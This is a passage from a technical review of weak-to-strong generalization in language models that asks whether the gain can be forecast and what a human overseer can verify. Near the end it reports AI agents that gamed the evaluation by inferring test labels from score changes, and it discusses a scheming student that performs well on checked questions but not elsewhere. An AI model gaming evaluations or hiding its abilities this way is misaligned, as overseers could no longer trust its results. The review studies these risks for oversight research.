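The last two columns agree to within 0.2%, so the reported values contain almost no information about whether the models' features are aligned. The ratio $d_{s\wedge w}/d_w$, which is supposed to predict PGR, is 0.87 for the two supervisors with 512 features and 0.58 for the three with 2,048. PGR tended to be higher where the ratio was lower, but this only shows that PGR tended to be higher for supervisors with more features.

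A test on movie-review sentiment with fully fine-tuned models has a similar weakness. Four BERT models of increasing size supervised Electra, and the ratio fell steadily from 0.012 to 0.002 as the supervisor grew. To make the models comparable, the team sampled a number of gradient coordinates proportional to the supervisor's parameter count. With this sampling, unrelated directions would give correlation dimensions of roughly 111, 53, 19 and 7, and the reported dimensions are 81, 39, 26 and 9. Comparing the two models' kernel matrices on the same inputs would avoid the random matching.

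The evidence for the noise mechanism is better. PGR rose when the team added noise to the training labels for the ages, a digit-classification task and the movie reviews. Some of the rise may come from a worse strong ceiling, if the ceiling model was also trained on the noisier labels. PGR fell as the supervisor received more true labels. A comparison of features does not capture the noise level or the number of labels, so two experiments with the same models can have quite different gains.

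### Similarity of mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares what the models answer instead of what they represent. Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models agree often by chance. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of them, whereas two models at 50% agree on half. The paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts this chance agreement:

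$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models agree if each draws its answer at random from its stated probabilities. For yes/no questions, the agreement expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer. If both averages are 0.8, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68, and a $c_{\text{obs}}$ of 0.84 gives a $\kappa_p$ of 0.5. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means the models agree as often as two unrelated models with the same accuracies would.

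Similarity, unlike misfit, is a forecast in the strict sense, because the team measured it on 1,000 validation questions before weak-to-strong training. Measuring it requires a trained supervisor, a classifier head so that the strong model can answer, and true labels to estimate $\bar p$. The team also tried a label-free alternative, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two models' output probabilities, which showed the same trend with more scatter.

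The correlation of −0.85 between similarity and the gain is the largest that any pre-training measure has reached on fully separate language tasks and models. However, the paper measures the gain over the strong model's accuracy before weak-to-strong training, while most others measure it over the supervisor's accuracy. On average, the strong model started at 75.1%, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student reached 82.5% and the ceiling was 86.3%. The paper's gain is therefore 7.4 points, of which 4.1 are the supervisor's initial lead over the strong model. The student gained 3.3 points over the supervisor, or 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

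A strong model that starts far behind its supervisor has a lot to gain by catching up, so controlling for the accuracy gap weakens the correlation between similarity and gain to −0.35. After the control, similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain, compared with 72% of the total variation before it.

Similarity also depends mostly on the task and varies little between model pairs on the same task. It can therefore help predict which tasks will benefit, but it is of little use for choosing a supervisor. For the same reason, the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations than to 180. With 15 observations, a partial correlation at least as strong as −0.35 would arise by chance about one time in five, although the paper gives a p-value below 0.01.

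The correlation also leaves out some failures that someone forecasting the gain would want to know about. The team tried three other weak models but dropped them after the student lost accuracy on some tasks, which happened when the supervisor was less accurate than the strong model was initially.

A more basic limitation is that $\kappa_p$ is symmetric. It has the same value whether the strong model knows things the supervisor doesn't or the reverse. The direction mattered in the team's analysis of the students' answers, where the student was correct 71.9% of the time when only the strong ceiling was right, but 42.2% of the time when only the supervisor was right.

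Suppose only the ceiling is right on 20% of questions and only the supervisor is right on 5%. At those rates, the student corrects about 14 points of the supervisor's errors and loses about 3 points of the supervisor's correct answers, a gain of roughly 11. If the shares are reversed, the student corrects about 4 points and loses about 12. The similarity between ceiling and supervisor is the same in both cases. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal with misfit when they swapped the roles of their two models.

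During training, the student learned some of what only the supervisor knew. It correctly answered 59% of the training questions that only the supervisor got right, and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. Much of this supervisor-only knowledge did not carry over to new questions. The team estimates that a student that perfectly combined both models' knowledge would reach 89.2% accuracy, almost 3 points above the usual ceiling.

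If differences between the two models' errors do drive the gain, the prospects for weak-to-strong generalization get worse as models improve. Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

### Inputs with an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the source of the gain in the training inputs. They assume that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use, or both. The supervisor labels inputs with the easy pattern reliably and is close to guessing on the rest. The student can therefore learn the hard pattern from inputs that contain both, because their labels are reliable. With enough of these inputs, it learns to answer questions that contain only the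 hard pattern. The share of inputs with both patterns is the overlap density.

This overlap differs from the correlation dimension. If every photograph of a car shows both the logo and the body, the overlap density is 100%, but the two models may use features that have nothing in common. Both theories would predict a large gain in that case.

Nobody knows in advance which inputs have both patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate it without true labels:

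1. Sort the inputs by the supervisor's confidence, and let a standard method for detecting abrupt changes choose a cutoff. Inputs below it count as having only the hard pattern.
2. For each remaining input, take the largest absolute inner product between its features and those of any hard-only input.
3. Choose a second cutoff in the same way. Inputs above it count as having both patterns, and the others as having only the easy one.

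The first step would fail if the supervisor were confidently wrong on hard inputs. The second step works if the hard pattern is detectable in the features. Shin and colleagues prove this for inputs drawn from Gaussian clusters, where the risk of mistaking an input with only the easy pattern for one with both patterns grows with the noise and the number of features.

One study used linear probes with EleutherAI's pair of models on 19 datasets. For each dataset, it built training sets in which the share of detected overlap inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose with that share, and the datasets fell into three groups. Where there were few overlap inputs or detection was noisy, the student did worse than its supervisor. In the middle group it did about as well or slightly better, and in the best group it came close to the ceiling.

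The experiment shows that choosing overlap inputs helps within a dataset. It doesn't show that a dataset's natural overlap density forecasts its gain, since the researchers set the share of overlap inputs. Raising that share also removes many wrong labels, because the supervisor is by construction confident on the detected overlap inputs, and the inputs they replace include those on which it is least confident. Removing wrong labels would help the student even if the hard pattern played no role. Comparing overlap inputs with easy-only inputs on which the supervisor is equally confident would separate the two effects.

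Shin and colleagues come closest to a forecast when they use the detector to choose between data sources. They split a dataset into two sources, one with 90% overlap inputs and the other with 10%. An algorithm then drew data over 25 rounds, balancing trying both sources against using the better one. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, students trained on this data outperformed students trained on data drawn at random from the two sources, averaged over 20 runs. Shin and colleagues caution against always expecting this result. The two sources also differed far more than real ones probably would, and they used the same detector to define the split and to choose between the sources.

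### Gains from the neighbourhood structure of the data

Shin and colleagues build on the theory in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). The earlier theory does not require dividing patterns into easy and hard ones. Each input has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as paraphrases of the same question. The theory requires that a student give an input and its neighbours the same answer, and that mislabelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion. With an expansion factor of 1, the neighbours of any sizeable fraction of a class's mislabelled inputs include at least the same fraction of its correctly labelled inputs.

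Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of a class and the student copies half of those errors. Because the student treats neighbouring examples alike, it must also be wrong on at least half of the correctly labelled 80%. It then disagrees with the weak labels on at least 50% of the class, the 10% it corrects plus at least 40% where it adds errors. A student that corrects every error disagrees on only 20%, so training to match the weak labels favours that student.

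For the fully robust case, the bound on the student's error is

$$\text{student error} \le \frac{\text{disagreement} - \alpha(2c'-1)}{1-2c'\alpha}, \qquad c' = \frac{c}{1-\alpha+c\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels and $c$ is the expansion factor. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 1, it gives 0 for the student that disagrees on 20% and 0.5 for the one that disagrees on 50%, which matches the example.

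None of this can be used directly as a forecast. Measuring expansion requires true labels to identify which weak labels are wrong, and the disagreement and robustness belong to the trained student. But the theory accounts for how the supervisor's errors are distributed, which the comparisons of models leave out. Two datasets can have the same supervisor accuracy and the same similarity between the models, while the supervisor's errors are scattered among correct labels in one and clustered together in the other. The student can correct the scattered errors much more easily. This fits Burns and colleagues' experiments, where students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than random ones.

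### Gains between models with identical features

In Moniri and Hassani's regression setting, the student can compensate for a supervisor trained with too small a regularization penalty, even though both models use exactly the same features. The variance formula of the intrinsic-dimension theory would rule out any gain here, because the student shares all of its supervisor's directions.

Suppose a supervisor is trained without a penalty on twice as many true labels as features, where the label noise has variance 0.5 and the true weights have squared length 1. In the limit of many features, its error above the noise is 0.50. A student with a very large number of weak labels learns the supervisor's weights divided by $1+\lambda_s$, where $\lambda_s$ is the student's penalty. With $\lambda_s$ = 0.5, the student shrinks every weight by a third and has an error of 0.33. If the supervisor had used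 the best penalty, 0.25, its error would have been 0.28, and no student penalty could improve on that.

Moniri and Hassani prove that the second result holds generally in this setting. A student never beats a supervisor whose penalty was at or above the optimum. When the supervisor's penalty was below the optimum, any sufficiently small student penalty gives a gain if the student has more weak labels than features. If it has fewer, the student's penalty must lie between two limits to give a gain, and in some cases no penalty works.

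A forecaster would therefore need the training settings of both models. The effective regularization penalty is often unknown, so it would be easier to retrain the supervisor with a larger penalty and score it on held-out true labels. If its score improves, the supervisor was under-regularized, and part of any weak-to-strong gain may only make up for that.

Moniri and Hassani describe two other ways to gain, both of which depend on the student. In the first, the student penalizes different directions by different amounts, in a way that suits the task, and can then outperform even an optimally penalized supervisor. Xue and colleagues' measure could in principle detect such a difference, since it accounts for how strongly each direction varies. In the second, a two-layer network learns an easy, task-specific component from the supervisor and keeps a harder one from its own pretraining.

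*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) removes the penalty as well. Its supervisor and student have the same features and both fit their training data exactly, so they differ only in that data. The student can still beat its supervisor, and whether it does depends only on the number of weak labels. The intrinsic-dimension formula includes that number only in a term for directions the models don't share, and these two models share all of them.

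## What a forecast would let an overseer verify

The weak-to-strong experiment models the situation of an overseer who must decide whether to trust a student whose hardest answers nobody can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people can't directly measure generalization on a task they can't evaluate. Someone who trains a model on easier tasks then has to predict how it will generalize to the hard one, or find a better way to evaluate the hard one. Forecasts would provide that prediction, but many of them need labels that this overseer doesn't have.

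### What the overseer can compute

| The overseer has | Measures available | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models and the weak labels | Xue and colleagues' kernel measure, misfit of a linear head, intrinsic and correlation dimensions, overlap density | Whether the student's disagreements are corrections |
| Also a few hundred trusted answers | Supervisor's accuracy, probe accuracy, LogME, kernel alignment, similarity of mistakes | Whether the sample represents the hard questions |
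| True labels for full training and test sets | Strong ceiling, gain, PGR, expansion | Nothing that needs a forecast |

The last row applies only in research, where researchers use full labels to test the forecasts. In the first row, every forecast of the gain depends on an assumption. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) cites a similar result by Polo and colleagues for evaluation in general, which is that weak labels don't determine a model's accuracy without strong assumptions about how they relate to the true labels.

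The second row is the most realistic, since an overseer can often check some questions or wait until the answers to others become known. Experts can also give partial answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that only rule out a wrong answer, which an expert may be able to give without knowing the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart disease.

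Such labels can still measure accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one wrong option at random. A student with accuracy $a$ picks the excluded option with probability $(1-a)/3$, so if it picks that option on 5% of the questions, its accuracy is about 85%. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3.5 points if experts gave full answers. The estimate will be too high if experts mostly exclude options that are obviously wrong, because the student will rarely pick those.

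### Uses for a forecast

Choosing among supervisors requires less trust in a forecast than its other uses do. In Xue and colleagues' experiment with Qwen-7B, the rank correlation between their measure and the student's error stayed at about 0.6 or higher under every combination of settings. If they were jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.6 would mean that the measure put two randomly chosen supervisors in the right order about 71% of the time. A wrong choice lowers the student's accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't require anyone to believe a particular answer. The overseer should still compare the measure with the supervisors' accuracy on held-out labels, which may work just as well.

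A forecast can also help reject a task that the student doesn't represent well enough. Suppose the overseer has 400 trusted answers, splits them into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after fitting it on the other four. The probes get 80% right overall. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400} = 0.02$, so the 95% margin is about 4 points and the true accuracy is probably between 76% and 84%. If the supervisor scores 70% on the same questions, a gain is plausible. If it scores 79%, the overseer can't tell from this sample which is better, and halving the margin would take 1,600 labels in total.

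A low probe score needs more careful interpretation, because fine-tuning can do better than a probe. On OpenAI's language tasks, the strong ceiling was 10 points higher than the probe score on average. If the probe scores 55%, with a margin of 5 points, and fine-tuning adds 10, the ceiling would be at most about 70%. A supervisor that scores 75% would then probably gain nothing from the student. This check would have ruled out student C from the misfit section. A high probe score doesn't guarantee a gain, since a probe can succeed on a concept that the model doesn't organize its representation around.

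Before training, the overseer can record a forecast of the student's accuracy on the trusted sample or its rate of disagreement with the supervisor, then compare the forecast with the finished run. If past runs landed within 3 points of their forecasts and this one misses by 10, the run needs inspection, because training may have failed or the student may have learned the supervisor's errors.

Unexpectedly good results deserve the same attention. One of the AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiments noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and used that answer instead of the weak labels. Most baseline methods recovered only about 20% of the gap, so the agent's result would have exceeded a forecast based on them. The agents' legitimate successes would have exceeded it too, so a result above the forecast is only a reason to investigate.

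### Trusted answers from easy questions

The margin of 4 points applies only to questions like those in the sample. If people can check a quarter of the questions and the student gets 80% of those right, its accuracy on the whole set could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the hard questions that people can't check.

The assumption is hard to justify for probes. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), probes trained on human labels work well, but nobody knows how well they generalize to questions too hard for people. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) simulated this generalization with tasks whose answers they knew. They trained a probe on simple number comparisons and used it to distinguish malicious from safe sequences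 of computer commands.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. Another probe, trained without labels on a balanced set of commands, reached 0.75 on the 8B model, so that model encoded more about the commands than the transferred probe found. Both models can presumably compare numbers, so a test on number comparisons probably wouldn't have revealed the difference to an overseer.

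In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether a weak label is correct. They trained it on one multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, then applied it to others and kept the weak labels it rated most likely to be correct. Of those labels, 98% were correct, compared with 69% when they trained the network on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another. The network also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

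The outcome of weak supervision can also change. In the image experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor labeled a different kind of data from what it had trained on, and the student learned from those labels. The student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

As a simple precaution, the overseer can sort the trusted sample by difficulty. If probe accuracy falls from 90% on the easiest third to 80% and then 70%, the overseer shouldn't assume more than 70% on questions that nobody can check. Flat accuracy is mildly reassuring, although questions beyond human ability may differ in kind from the hardest ones in the sample.

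### Objections to relying on forecasts

A forecast of the average gain doesn't show which answers are right. If it correctly puts the student at 85% on 10,000 questions, about 1,500 answers are wrong, and the overseer doesn't know which. Scores for individual answers can help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small labelled sample from the target task to choose a cutoff for their trust scores. If $n$ labelled examples score above the cutoff and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, the true error rate above the cutoff is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no higher than

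$$U = \hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The most inclusive cutoff with $U$ at most 10% kept 16.1% of the weak labels, and the actual error rate stayed below 10%. With $\delta$ = 0.05, meeting this limit takes about 150 labelled examples above the cutoff if none are wrong, and about 600 if 5% are wrong. The guarantee holds for a cutoff fixed in advance, so searching through many cutoffs weakens it.

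An overseer could apply the same procedure to the student's answers. But on chess puzzles, the trust scores were higher for easier puzzles, so the overseer might get reliable answers mainly to the questions where it needed the least help.

A second worry is that the student learns to predict what its supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues discuss this risk for models trained on human judgements, and the essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* adds that imitation becomes easier if the strong model's pretraining data contain a lot of text from the weak model. A probe for the true answers can be equally accurate whether the student learns to give those answers or to imitate its supervisor.

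Opinions can be salient to a model. When Canavan and colleagues added a note to each mathematics problem saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. They tested prompts and probes rather than weak-to-strong training, so the evidence is indirect.

The overseer can measure how well the student's frozen features predict the supervisor's mistakes. This takes trusted labels, and 400 labeled questions yield only 80 mistakes if the supervisor is 80% accurate. The estimated share of mistakes that the student can predict then has a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish mistakes that are easy to copy from nearly random ones, at least on the questions people can check.

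Disagreement between student and supervisor is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the student is correcting errors or that it has learned a different concept. Canavan and colleagues asked a model whether political statements were factually correct. For almost every method they tried, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. A student that did the same would have a large misfit with an accurate supervisor. Testing whether the student's answers are logically consistent doesn't distinguish the two cases, because a classifier based on an arbitrary feature can be just as consistent.

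The best use of trusted labels is to check questions where the student and supervisor disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of yes/no questions, and the overseer checks 100 of these at random. If the student is right on 70, its estimated gain over the supervisor is $0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.3)$, or 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Checking 400 questions drawn from the whole set would give a margin of 4.3 points, so the targeted check is more precise with a quarter of the labels. The targeted check requires a trained student, although a linear head on frozen features could serve as a trial before full fine-tuning. It also requires someone who can judge the disagreements, which may be the hardest questions.

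The most serious objection is that the student might be scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Such a student might answer the trusted questions well and behave differently when it doesn't expect to be checked. Its representations might show that it knows the right answers without showing whether it will give them. Canavan and colleagues leave scheming models out of their study, and none of the experiments on forecasting the gain include any.

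Two arguments partly support treating a good forecast as evidence that a model isn't scheming, but neither is strong enough. The first is that a measurement taken on a pretrained model is harder to manipulate than an answer, because nobody has yet trained the model to produce particular activations. This advantage may disappear once developers select or train models to score well on the measure. The second is that a probe might find correct answers in a student that gives wrong ones, which could reveal that the student is withholding ability. But OpenAI's ordinary students showed a similar gap, so the signal would produce false alarms.

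Using several forecasts doesn't help much with this objection. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments become overconfident if people treat evidence with shared assumptions as independent. Probe accuracy, LogME and kernel alignment can all use the same model's activations, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

### The effect of the training method

The measures computed from pretrained models have the same value whichever training method comes next. The method can change PGR a great deal, even with the same two models and the same task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares seven methods, including plain fine-tuning, with Qwen-14B as the student:

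| Supervisor | Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Lowest PGR | Highest PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 32.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −15.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 2.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 44.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 17.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 9.4% | 44.6% |

The differences between methods range from 23 to 35 points, about as large as the differences between tasks. The paper's own method has the highest PGR in all six rows. It trains the strong model to predict whether it knows an answer, and uses the model's own answer when it predicts that it does. This training uses true labels from another dataset, so part of the improvement may come from that extra information.

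A forecast may not rank tasks correctly under a new method, because the method can change PGR by different amounts on different tasks. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, OpenAI's confidence loss raised PGR by 15 points on SciQ and lowered it by 15 on BoolQ. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, it raised PGR by about 15 points on both.

Wen and colleagues' agents found even larger differences. On chat preferences, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Qwen3 4B, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked for a combined 800 hours and found a method that reached 0.97, and their other methods reached 0.62 to 0.93. These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic, because unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Still, the best method did twice as well as the best human-tuned one on coding, which the agents hadn't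 worked on.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, used the student's frozen representations to choose training examples. Among other criteria, it favoured examples whose weak labels were easy to predict from the representation and matched the weak labels of similar inputs. EleutherAI had found that using probes as filters did worse than plain fine-tuning. The same kind of information about a model can therefore help or hurt, depending on how training uses it.

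Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a similar effect for filtering but measure recovery differently. OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% on knowledge questions before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the most trusted weak labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. Filtering raised recovery from 12% to 96% when measured from the untrained student's score, and from 83% to 99% when measured from the supervisor's score of 43.1%, as in PGR. The first improvement looks so large partly because of its baseline, since the untrained student already scored far above its supervisor.

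The ceiling depends on the method too. On chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B scored 39.9% after training on true labels and 44.1% after training on the same number of trusted weak labels. Replacing the few trusted labels that didn't match the official moves with those moves gave a score of 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the student trained on. A forecast that uses a probe to estimate the ceiling wouldn't include that effect.

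Even with a single method, the result can depend on when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that learns from a simpler model. With abundant data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early on, but further training can undo some of the improvement. The frozen features are the same at both points, so a forecast of PGR has to specify a training recipe, including the stopping rule, and the evidence for it applies only to that recipe.

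### A fair test

A convincing test would follow the overseer's constraints from the start:

1. Choose the measure, the layer, the settings and the direction of the prediction on a set of development tasks, then publish them.
2. Compute forecasts for held-out tasks, with a trusted sample made up only of their easier questions, and submit them before training any students.
3. Train every student with plain fine-tuning and at least one improved method, using several random seeds.
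4. Report final accuracy, gain and PGR, with a rule set in advance for leaving out PGR when the supervisor is too close to the ceiling.
5. Compare the forecasts with predictions from the two models' sizes and the supervisor's accuracy on the trusted sample.

Step 1 matters because trying many settings and keeping the best can produce an impressive correlation, as with the settings for Xue and colleagues' measure. Allowing only one submission in step 2 keeps the scores from leaking true labels. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether PGR rose. Submission limits stopped this only when they were very strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

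The forecast must be compared with a baseline that uses only model size, because size already predicts some of the outcome. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when a 7B model supervised another 7B model than when a 1.5B model did. Improvements were also larger from 3B to 7B than from 1.5B to 3B. The test should also include a strong model trained directly on the trusted sample, since an overseer with enough labels may not need the weak supervisor.

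To test the step from easy to hard questions, researchers could use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, an idea from Bowkis and colleagues. The non-experts would supply the trusted sample and make the forecast, and the experts would grade the student on every question. The results should include cases where the student does worse than its supervisor, because an overseer most needs a warning about those.

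The number of tasks limits what the test can show, since runs on the same task aren't independent. With 20 held-out tasks, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the measure could be nearly useless or very good. The test should also compare the average size of the forecasting errors with the average error from predicting the development tasks' mean gain every time. A measure that ranks tasks well but doesn't beat this baseline can help choose where to train, but the overseer can't use its forecasts to check a finished run.
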